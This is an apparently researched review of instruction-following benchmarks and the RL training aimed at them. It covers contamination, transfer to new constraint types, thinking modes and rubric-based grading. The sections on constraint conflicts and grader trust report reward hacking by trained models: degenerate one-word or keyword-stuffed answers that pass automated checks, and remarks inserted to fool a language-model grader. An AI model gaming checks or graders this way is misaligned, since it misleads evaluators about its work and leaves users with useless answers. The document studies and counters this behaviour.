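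Most of the benchmark's prompts combine test constraints with real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. These requests had never appeared in WildChat's public release, and people checked that each constraint made sense for its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts with at most two constraints each.

A developer who trains on the 29 training types should therefore see neither the test's constraints nor its requests during training. The two lists still overlap slightly. Both include placing a given keyword as the m-th word of the n-th sentence and using one keyword once and another twice, though the test version of the second constraint adds two more keywords. Such close matches are too few to explain a gain of 20 points.

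### The gap in 2025 and in 2026

In 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench. Alibaba reports an IFEval score of 85.0 for Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, at least 35 points higher than the model's IFBench score.

Many newer models have a much smaller gap. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe a model that Amazon trained from the public base model of GLM-4.5-Air, and compare it with others of similar size:

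| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 79.5 | 29.3 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 | 49.4 |
| Mistral, 119B | 84.0 | 48.0 | 36.0 |
| Solar-Open | 88.0 | 57.7 | 30.3 |
| GPT-OSS, 117B | 88.9 | 69.0 | 19.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 91.3 | 68.6 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 122B | 93.4 | 76.1 | 17.3 |
| Rufus-Air | 95.4 | 76.9 | 18.5 |

Amazon ran the tests for INTELLECT-3, GLM-4.5-Air, Nemotron-3-Super and Rufus-Air, and took the other models' scores from public sources. INTELLECT-3, GLM-4.5-Air and Rufus-Air share one base model, but their IFBench scores range from 29.3 to 76.9, so the difference comes from later training.

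In May 2026, Ai2 reported that Grok 4.20 led IFBench with 82.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of a broader index of ability. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which ran these tests, told Ai2 that training on code and tool use rarely improves instruction following. By November, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3%, almost unchanged. Nemotron-Cascade 2, which has only 30 billion parameters but went through IF-RL, had already reached 82.9%.

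IFBench's test list has been public since 2025, so developers can now train on its constraint types, as they did on IFEval's. A high IFBench score in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of general skill than one from when the benchmark was new.

### Three explanations for a high IFEval score

A model can score well on IFEval because it trained on the test prompts or close copies of them (contamination), because it trained on the same constraint types in new prompts, or because it is good at following instructions in general.

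Contamination does occur. Chang and colleagues screened a mixture of nine million public SFT examples for phrases from the benchmarks they planned to use, and removed 21 that matched IFEval and 130 that matched IFBench. These are very few, but other developers who use the same public data without screening it would train on them.

Memorised prompts probably explain little of the best scores. When Dong and colleagues required success on four rephrased versions of each IFEval prompt, the leading open model's score fell only from 92.1% to 88.9%. A model that had memorised the wording should have dropped more. The leading model's score fell further, to 80.6%, on four versions with altered constraints or tasks.

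A lower score on IFBench than on IFEval doesn't by itself show whether a model has learned a general skill or only IFEval's 25 constraint types. Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap as a sign that most models overfit to IFEval's types, but IFBench may simply be harder. For example, alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables, an IFBench task, is much harder than adding a postscript for IFEval. A model with no special preparation for either test would therefore still do worse on IFBench.

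A crossover experiment would answer this question. Researchers would randomly split constraint types into sets A and B, train one copy of a model on each set, and test both copies on both sets. Suppose the copy trained on A gains 12 points on A, and the copy trained on B gains 3 points on A. Both copies took the same test, so its difficulty can't explain the 9-point difference. If training had taught a general skill, the two gains would be about equal.

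### What IF-RL taught and how far it carried

The main IF-RL experiments come fairly close to this design. Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from the public SFT data of Tülu 3, an Ai2 model, and added constraints from IFEval's 25 types and the 29 new training types. They then used RL to train several models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, rewarding them for each constraint they met. A run of 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

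| Starting model | IFEval, before | IFEval, after | IFBench, before | IFBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |

All the IFBench gains are far larger than sampling error, which is just under 3 points for a score near 45%. The Tülu model gained more points on IFBench (19.1) than on IFEval (11.1), but it had more room to improve on IFBench. Training removed 59% of its failures on IFEval and 26% on IFBench. Within IFBench, the model improved most on word constraints, such as avoiding repeated words, where its score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Its score on counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

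The two base models ended about 8 points higher on IFBench than the two instruction-tuned Tülu and Qwen models, despite lower or similar IFEval scores. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the better transfer to the reasoning that the base models wrote out before answering. But the base models also had no earlier training in giving helpful answers, so they may have more readily sacrificed the quality of the answer to meet the constraint. Training an instruction-tuned model with the same reasoning format would separate the two explanations.

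In another experiment, the researchers always trained on all 29 new types and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many they added. So training on IFEval's types mainly helped with those same types, as one would expect if much of the learning is specific to a type.

A model can also score high on IFEval while improving very little on IFBench. When Pyatkin and colleagues compared training algorithms on the same prompts, RL brought the Tülu model to 89.7 on IFEval and 30.6 on IFBench, while DPO brought it to 79.7 and 29.3. RL's lead over DPO was 10 points on the familiar constraint types in IFEval but only about 1 point on the new ones in IFBench.

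Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, compared two sources of training prompts. One was IFEval itself, split into 433 prompts for training and 108 for testing. The other was a sample of 2,000 prompts from IFBench's training data. From each source, they created related prompts by altering one constraint at a time, built 12,000 pairs of better and worse responses, and trained with DPO.

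| Model and training prompts | IFEval, held-out prompts | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 71.2 | 26.5 |
| Qwen, IFEval prompts | 90.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, IFBench training prompts | 82.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 80.6 | 22.5 |
| Llama, IFEval prompts | 88.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama, IFBench training prompts | 88.7 | 34.4 |

Training the Qwen model on IFEval's prompts gave it an extra 8.5 points on IFEval and no advantage on IFBench. For the Llama model, the source of the prompts made almost no difference on either test, and training only on IFEval's prompts raised its IFBench score by 13.9 points. This is good evidence that training on IFEval's types of constraint can improve performance on new types, though the amount varies between models. The sampling error on IFEval is nearly 4 points because the test used only 108 held-out prompts.

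### New numbers, missing categories and longer lists

Pyatkin and colleagues also tested smaller departures from the training data by varying the number or keyword that many constraints contain. In one run, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, with similar shifts for the other constraints. It scored consistently lower on IFEval than a second model trained on the test's own ranges. A third model, trained on wider ranges that included the test's, did about as well as the second and often better. So even within one constraint type, a model doesn't fully apply the rule to numbers outside its training range, and training on a wider range is a simple remedy.

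In the ablation of whole categories, leaving out length or keyword constraints did the most harm. One possible reason is that letter case and formatting benefit more from practice on other constraints. Another is that the model had much less to learn about formatting, since it already met 94.2% of those constraints before training, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints. Scores on the omitted category alone, before and after training, would show whether anything transferred.

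Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints also gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Llama-Nemotron, which was trained on prompts with up to ten constraints, may have benefited in the same way.

### When the constraint displaces the task

Pyatkin and colleagues show that a constraint can conflict with a task, using the example of a user who asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A useful recipe needs to repeat words such as "the" and "cream". They found that many models favour the recipe, while models trained with IF-RL tend to favour the constraint.

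A checking program gives full reward to a list of unrelated words if none of them repeats. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the model raises its reward in ways that make its responses worse. One training prompt contained a word problem about a flower shop's profits and required at least 972 words, several keywords and six highlighted passages. The model ignored the problem and wrote the keywords in bold over and over.

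The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 during IF-RL. When GPT-4.1 judged responses against the request without the constraint, it also rated the trained model's responses lower than the starting model's. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a preference model to the reward. A response that met some constraints gained 1 point if the preference model scored it highly and lost half a point if not. This raised AlpacaEval to 31.6 but left IFEval at 86.1 and IFBench at 30, so the model kept nearly half of its IFEval gain and less than a quarter of its IFBench gain. This run lasted only 1,100 steps, which may account for part of the difference.

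Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the same trade-off in five settings: two small Qwen3 models, each with thinking on and off, and the Tülu model. IF-RL raised the average IFBench score from 27.0 to 44.9, while average answer quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. GPT-5.6 Sol rated quality from 1 to 10 against the request alone. One trained model, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, replied only "config".

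Some loss of quality is unavoidable, since a recipe without repeated words will be a worse recipe. To find out how much was avoidable, Yoon and colleagues changed the reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y, given a request x and a constraint c, satisfies:

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | x, y) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the chance that the response meets the constraint, which the checker measures. The second is how likely the response is given the request alone, which ordinary IF-RL does not measure. A list of bold keywords scores high on the first factor and very low on the second.

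Rewarding the second factor directly also failed, because the model learned to write long, repetitive text that was easy to predict. Yoon and colleagues instead rewarded values within a range. To set the range before training, they sampled one response to the request with the constraint and one without it, and calculated each response's average log-probability per token under the starting model, given only the request. Suppose these averages are −1.5 and −0.9. During training, a response at −5 that meets the constraint gets only the checker's reward, one at −1.2 gets a bonus of 0.1, and one at −0.5 gets nothing because it is too predictable.

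With this reward, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6 and quality stayed at 4.6. The IFBench gain was less than half that from ordinary IF-RL. Among responses that failed the constraint before training and passed it afterward, quality fell by 0.3 points on average, compared with 2.1 under ordinary IF-RL. Much of the quality loss under ordinary IF-RL was therefore avoidable. The smaller IFBench gain probably better reflects what the models learned about combining a constraint with a proper answer, although the stricter reward may also have slowed their learning.

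Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on three benchmarks whose requirements include content, style and usefulness. Ordinary IF-RL improved on the starting model in 14 of 45 comparisons. It did so in four of the five on format and length, and in 10 of the other 40. The Tülu model's score for format rose from 51.4 to 55.4, while its score for useful and factual answers fell from 58.9 to 50.0.

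Released models show the same pattern. In all three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the checkpoint after RL met more of IFBench's constraints but gave lower-quality answers than the one before RL. Part of Olmo 3's large final-stage gain on IFBench may therefore reflect over-optimisation. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation of a topic scored 9.3 out of 10 when the prompt contained only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed IFBench's check.

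Among the frontier models tested, higher IFBench scores tended to go with lower answer quality. A model with a middling IFBench score may therefore give fuller answers than one with a higher score, which could be one reason Claude models rank lower on IFBench than on broader tests.

### Constraints on one section at a time

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) includes the task itself in the reward. In its benchmark, a model drafts a document from a topic and an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For instance, in a document on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must be in German, contain the word "tournament" at least three times and describe how the event began. A program checks the language and the keyword, and a language model judges the content.

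Goldstein and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on their own data and on IFBench's training constraints. They trained to step 390, but the scores below come from step 180. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench test more complex instructions and do not closely resemble either training set.

| Test | Before training | Trained on IFBench's training constraints | Trained on LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
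| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

LIFT training raised scores on LIFT by 40 points but barely improved them on any other test. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that only LIFT training improved AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, but those gains were below 1 point and could easily be due to chance. IFBench's training constraints transferred well to IFBench but hardly at all to LIFT, where a model has to apply rules section by section and cover the requested content.

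LIFT did prevent the collapse in response length. Training on IFBench's constraints shrank the median response on held-out prompts from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, and to 18 by step 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of alternative history about the 1911 revolution in China, with no word used more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and got full reward. With LIFT training, the median stayed above 380 words.

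LIFT's content checks are imperfect. Human annotators rejected 78 of 305 sampled responses, and the judge accepted 45 of those 78. The reward also weights each content, language and keyword requirement equally, so a response with poor content could still earn much of it. Even so, the content checks appear to have discouraged one-word answers.

The benchmark also shows that gains partly transfer when only the scope of a constraint changes. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on constraints for single sections, on constraints for the whole response, or on both. Its score on whole-response tasks rose from 60.4 to 80.5 with single-section training alone, and to 89.6 with both. Single-section training therefore produced about 69% of the gain from combined training. On single-section tasks, whole-response training produced about 47% of the combined gain.

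The whole-response scores should be read with some caution because some of these tasks may be impossible to complete fully. The researchers didn't check every combination of constraints for conflicts, and conflicts matter more when all the constraints apply to the same text. GPT-5.5 and the much weaker GPT-5 nano both average 0.71 on whole-response tasks, although GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 on single-section tasks and GPT-5 nano scores 0.59.

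Rufus-Air has both the broadest gains and the broadest training of these models. In its IF-RL stage, Chang and colleagues combined 14,000 prompts containing several checkable constraints with 13,000 conversations in which users revised earlier requests or tried to distract the model. A response earned a reward only if it met every requirement, including those that a language model had to judge. Over 90 steps, IFBench rose from 63.8 to 77.8 and AdvancedIF from 45.5 to 62.9. Because AdvancedIF and the training data both include long conversations and system prompts, much of the 17-point gain on AdvancedIF may come from practice on the same kinds of instruction.

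## Do the gains hold with thinking switched on, and for instructions no program can check?

In finished Qwen3 models, switching thinking on changes the overall IFEval score by only a few points, and whether the score rises or falls depends on how the tester runs the model. Thinking has a larger effect on which constraints the model meets. Finished reasoning models still often fail to follow instructions that need judgment. The best tests of such instructions came out after R1, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, so those models have no stage-by-stage scores on these tests.

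### The same weights in both modes

In a June 2026 study, Senthil Kumar ran five finished Qwen3 models on all 541 IFEval prompts, once with thinking on and once with it off, keeping the weights and user prompts the same. Alibaba had already published scores for these models in both modes. Kumar's and Alibaba's figures are both strict prompt-level scores, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures where available.

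| Model | Senthil Kumar, off | Senthil Kumar, on | Change | Alibaba, off | Alibaba, on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | −3.5 | 68.2 | 72.5 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | −2.4 | 81.2 | 81.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 73.8 | −1.3 | 83.0 | 85.0 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | −0.6 | 84.8 | 85.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | −2.2 | 83.2 | 85.0 | +1.8 |

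Thinking lowered the score at every model size in one set of tests and raised it at every size in the other. Most of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. In Senthil Kumar's runs, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail, and at that rate none of the five drops reaches two standard errors. The agreement across sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models are closely related and answered the same prompts.

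Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token, while Alibaba sampled with some randomness. Qwen's documentation warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can lower performance and cause endless repetition. The 2026 paper *When are likely answers right?* describes a related problem. It found that Qwen3's scores with thinking on declined most on IFEval, and it attributes such declines mostly to responses that hit the token limit before reaching an answer.

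Scoring errors could add to the damage. In at least one of the experiments, Senthil Kumar removed the reasoning with a search pattern that needs both an opening and a closing marker. If the closing marker was missing, the checker would have scored the reasoning as the answer. The answer lengths are consistent with this happening occasionally. With thinking on, the 4B model's median answer was 9 words shorter but its mean was 34 words longer, so a few answers must have been very long.

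Senthil Kumar's scores are 9 to 14 points below Alibaba's with thinking on and 6 to 8 points below with thinking off. Decoding in thinking mode therefore can't explain the whole gap, and something else in the set-up probably differed too.

The 73.9 that Qwen3-32B scored with thinking on in Senthil Kumar's set-up doesn't show that the gain from later training vanishes in outside tests. The score is almost the same as the 73.0 that Alibaba reported after reasoning RL, before mode fusion and general RL added 12 points, but the earlier checkpoint would probably also have scored lower in Senthil Kumar's set-up.

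### Better at counting, worse at exact form

Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups by how thinking affected them in Qwen3, then applied the same groups to four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family.

| Group | Examples | Change in Qwen3 | Change in Hunyuan models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Total word count, letter frequency, number of highlighted sections | +5.3 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
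| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all capitals, a fixed closing phrase | −8.5 | −5.3 to −9.6 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Required keywords, forbidden words, JSON | +0.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Qwen3's own results determined the constraint groups, so the split in Qwen3 is partly built in. The Hunyuan models are the real test of it. Thinking raised the overall score of three of them by 1.5 to 3.3 points and left the fourth unchanged, but all four did better on planning constraints and worse on precision constraints.

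Much of the precision loss involved answers whose length changed a lot. When Senthil Kumar compared only Qwen3 answers of similar length in the two modes, the loss shrank to about 2 points, while the planning gain stayed around 4. A longer answer can more easily break a rule against commas. The same pattern would appear if unfinished reasoning reached the checker, because such text would rarely be all in capitals or end with the required phrase.

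Models often reason about a constraint and still don't meet it. Qwen3-1.7B was asked for two poems with at least 300 words in total. It planned 150 words for each, wrote 247 altogether and added a note giving the count as 300. Qwen3-4B was asked for an employee-evaluation form using the letter "i" fewer than six times. It counted the letter in its planned headings, got five, and then wrote a form with 69. Across the planning constraints, there was almost no correlation (0.02) between how closely the reasoning addressed the constraint and whether the answer met it.

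The most relevant part of the reasoning usually came in the first third of the trace. That fits Fu and colleagues' finding on MathIF that a reminder just before the answer helps.

Senthil Kumar also copied internal activations for the prompt from the mode that passed into the mode that failed, then generated the answer again. For 52% of the precision failures and 31% of the planning failures, at least one copy reversed the failure. Senthil Kumar takes this as a sign that information about exact form is easier to recover from the model's processing of the prompt. But the two versions of the prompt are identical until the thinking-off version adds an empty reasoning block, and the copying stopped before that block. Qwen3 processes text from left to right, so its activations for the identical text should already have been the same, and copying them should have changed almost nothing. The reversals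 may come from rounding differences or from settings in the second run.

The newer Qwen3.6-27B shows a loosely similar weakness. On the character-level tasks in *SyntaxBench* (2026), it sometimes did worse with thinking on, while a Gemma model of similar size scored about the same with thinking on or off on four of the easier tasks.

### Writing and grading a rubric

To test whether a model follows instructions that a program can't check, people write a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, and a language model grades the response on each one.

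He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, present Meta's benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Experts at Surge, a company that supplies training data, wrote every prompt and rubric. The benchmark has three parts:

- 402 single messages, each with six or more instructions
- 736 conversations, averaging about 8 turns, in which earlier instructions still apply
- 507 conversations, averaging about 11 turns, with instructions in the system prompt

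For the multi-turn conversations, an expert chatted with a language model and then wrote the last message. The team kept only prompts that led a model to break an instruction in its final reply. OpenAI's o3-mini grades the final reply, which passes only if it meets every criterion.

A rubric from the same project has seven criteria for a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks, including the number of hikes, their order by walking time and the replacement of two trails from the previous turn. One response met six but put the trail names only in bold when the user had also wanted italics and underlining, so it would score zero under the benchmark's rule.

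*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes a denser test from Surge itself, with 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria. The prompts resemble professional work, such as scheduling and business writing, and some criteria cover needs the user doesn't state. The experts read several responses and put the user's aim in their own words before writing criteria.

They then test each criterion on the grading model. An expert marks a response by hand and checks that the model gives the same verdict. The expert then edits the response so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the model's verdict changes too. One criterion, that a poem avoid alliteration, failed because the model flagged "his heart" as alliteration. The author fixed it by defining alliteration more precisely.

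### What finished models still get wrong

He and colleagues tested four reasoning models with normal thinking and with as little thinking as each allowed.

| Model | Single message, thinking | Single message, minimal | Earlier turns, thinking | Earlier turns, minimal | System prompt, thinking | System prompt, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 72.8 | 73.1 |
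| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 82.2 | 73.3 | 74.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 60.7 | 59.5 | 54.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 |

Thinking helped most when all the instructions were in a single message, adding 6.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 for instructions from earlier turns and 1.4 for system prompts. The system-prompt gain was within the noise for three of the four models.

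Long conversations seem to be harder in themselves. System-prompt rubrics average 9.8 criteria, against 7.4 for single messages, which makes meeting all of them less likely. But if GPT-5 met each criterion independently at its single-message rate, it would still pass about 83% of the system-prompt tasks, and it passed 73%. Instructions from earlier turns have the shortest rubrics, at 6.1 criteria, so rubric length can't explain the lower scores there. However, the three parts use different prompts, and the filter for difficult prompts may have been stricter in some parts than in others.

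ComplexConstraints leaves more room for improvement. In June 2026, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every criterion on 40.4% of the prompts, followed by GPT-5.5 at 38.7%, Qwen3.7 Max at 36.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 26.7%. With only 75 prompts, the standard error near the top is almost 6 points, so the order of the leading models is unreliable. A model with a low score can still meet most criteria. With about 21 criteria per prompt, a model with an independent 96% chance of meeting each one would pass only about 40% of prompts.

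Requirements on content can be harder for weak models to meet than requirements a program can check. On LIFT, Goldstein and colleagues found that GPT-5 nano's score fell faster when they added criteria that a language model judges than when they added criteria that a program checks. GPT-5.5's score fell only mildly with either kind.

On some instructions that need a judge to grade, reasoning models do much better than direct-answer models. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) has 1,012 prompts that go against normal training, such as requests for deliberately wrong answers or for advice without lists or paragraph breaks. On the English half, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter thinking model scored 54.2 and its instruct counterpart 40.3. In the smaller pair, the thinking model scored 49.2 and the instruct model 30.4. But on prompts that required correcting the question, the larger thinking model scored only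 5.9, against 34.8 for its instruct counterpart. The models in each pair also differ in training, so thinking alone may not explain the gaps.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, compares thinking and non-thinking modes in five model families. Thinking generally helped more with remembering and carrying out what the user had said than with holding back from an action, where the two modes scored almost the same.

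All of these comparisons use finished models. Their failures show that instruction following remains incomplete, but a model that fails half the prompts may still have gained a great deal from its last training stages.

### Training with rubrics as the reward

Among models with known training stages, Qwen3-32B improved on Multi-IF, which tests multi-turn instructions, and Rufus-Air improved on AdvancedIF, where a judge grades the responses. But programs check the constraints in Multi-IF, and Rufus-Air's gain came from a stage that trained on conversations similar to those in AdvancedIF.

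RL with rubric-based rewards provides a stronger argument for general improvement. Mehta and colleagues trained a thinking version of Qwen3-4B on about 900 single-message prompts. The reward was the share of rubric criteria met, as graded by GPT-5-mini. They then tested the model on two outside benchmarks, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, the second of which has 273 multi-turn conversations with their own rubrics.

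| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ComplexConstraints, held-out prompts (share of criteria met) | 57.9 | 73.4 |
| AdvancedIF, single message | 34.1 | 40.1 |
| AdvancedIF, earlier turns | 28.8 | 35.9 |
| AdvancedIF, system prompt | 22.5 | 34.9 |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1 | 51.2 |
| MultiChallenge, retaining instructions | 23.6 | 45.7 |

Training on single messages thus also improved performance in conversations. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 20 requirements takes the same skill whether they arrive together or over several turns, but they leave testing this to future work. Alternatively, training may have helped the model finish its reasoning within the token limit, which would raise every score in the table. Comparing how many responses reached an answer before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

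AdvancedIF is a less independent test of transfer than it appears. Mehta and colleagues stress that different people designed its rubrics, but Surge supplied experts for both projects, so the writing in the two may be similar. MultiChallenge is the better test, and its 10-point gain is more than three standard errors by the rule of thumb for paired scores, though the result comes from a single training run.

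He and colleagues found a smaller effect in Llama 4 Maverick, which isn't a reasoning model. They trained it on prompts from Surge with rubrics written by another model. Its AdvancedIF average rose from 51.4 to 58.1, with the largest gain on system prompts, from 42.4 to 51.5. MultiChallenge rose by 2.9 points, which could be chance. IFEval barely moved, from 89.9 to 90.0, so a model that already scores high on IFEval can get better at judged instructions with almost no change in that score.

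Rubric rewards may also help models use tools. Mehta and colleagues report that RL on simulated customer-support tasks raised GLM 4.6's score on a separate test of retail customer service from 68.7 to 76.1.

The two groups disagree about partial credit. Mehta and colleagues argue that it gives the model more information than a pass-or-fail reward. When He and colleagues compared the two, the pass-or-fail reward produced the higher average score, 58.1 against 53.6. Partial credit did better on instructions from earlier turns but lowered the single-message score to 49.8, which is 11 points below where the model started. One comparison with mixed results doesn't settle the question.

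In all three cases, the researchers added rubric training to a finished model. The gains show that such a stage can improve how well a model follows judged instructions, but not that it restores an ability the model had lost.

### How far to trust the grader

A model trained against a language-model grader can learn to influence the grader. In early runs, He and colleagues saw responses with remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader into giving a higher reward. They added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against responses that stop mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem.

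Even without such tricks, graders make mistakes. He and colleagues measured agreement with human experts using the F1 score, which combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. A perfect grader scores 1. Training Llama 4 Maverick on human verdicts raised its score from 0.515 to 0.728. The o3-mini model that grades AdvancedIF scored 0.723. Goldstein and colleagues report 0.73 for the judge in LIFT.

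These errors matter more when a response must meet every criterion to pass. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a response meets. A perfect response would then pass a 6-criterion rubric 89% of the time and a 21-criterion rubric only 65% of the time. Some failures on ComplexConstraints may therefore be grading errors, although its authors' checks on each criterion should reduce them. Wrongly accepting criteria that a response missed would instead inflate scores.

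A before-and-after comparison with the same grader avoids part of this problem, since a constant error affects both scores, but it doesn't help if training teaches the model to write in a way that graders favour. Mehta and colleagues read pairs of responses from before and after training and saw no general decline in quality, but they give no human scores for AdvancedIF or MultiChallenge. Choosing the grading model and prompt separately for each kind of instruction can make grading much more accurate. In *Inverse IFEval*, this raised agreement with human verdicts from 88% to 98%.
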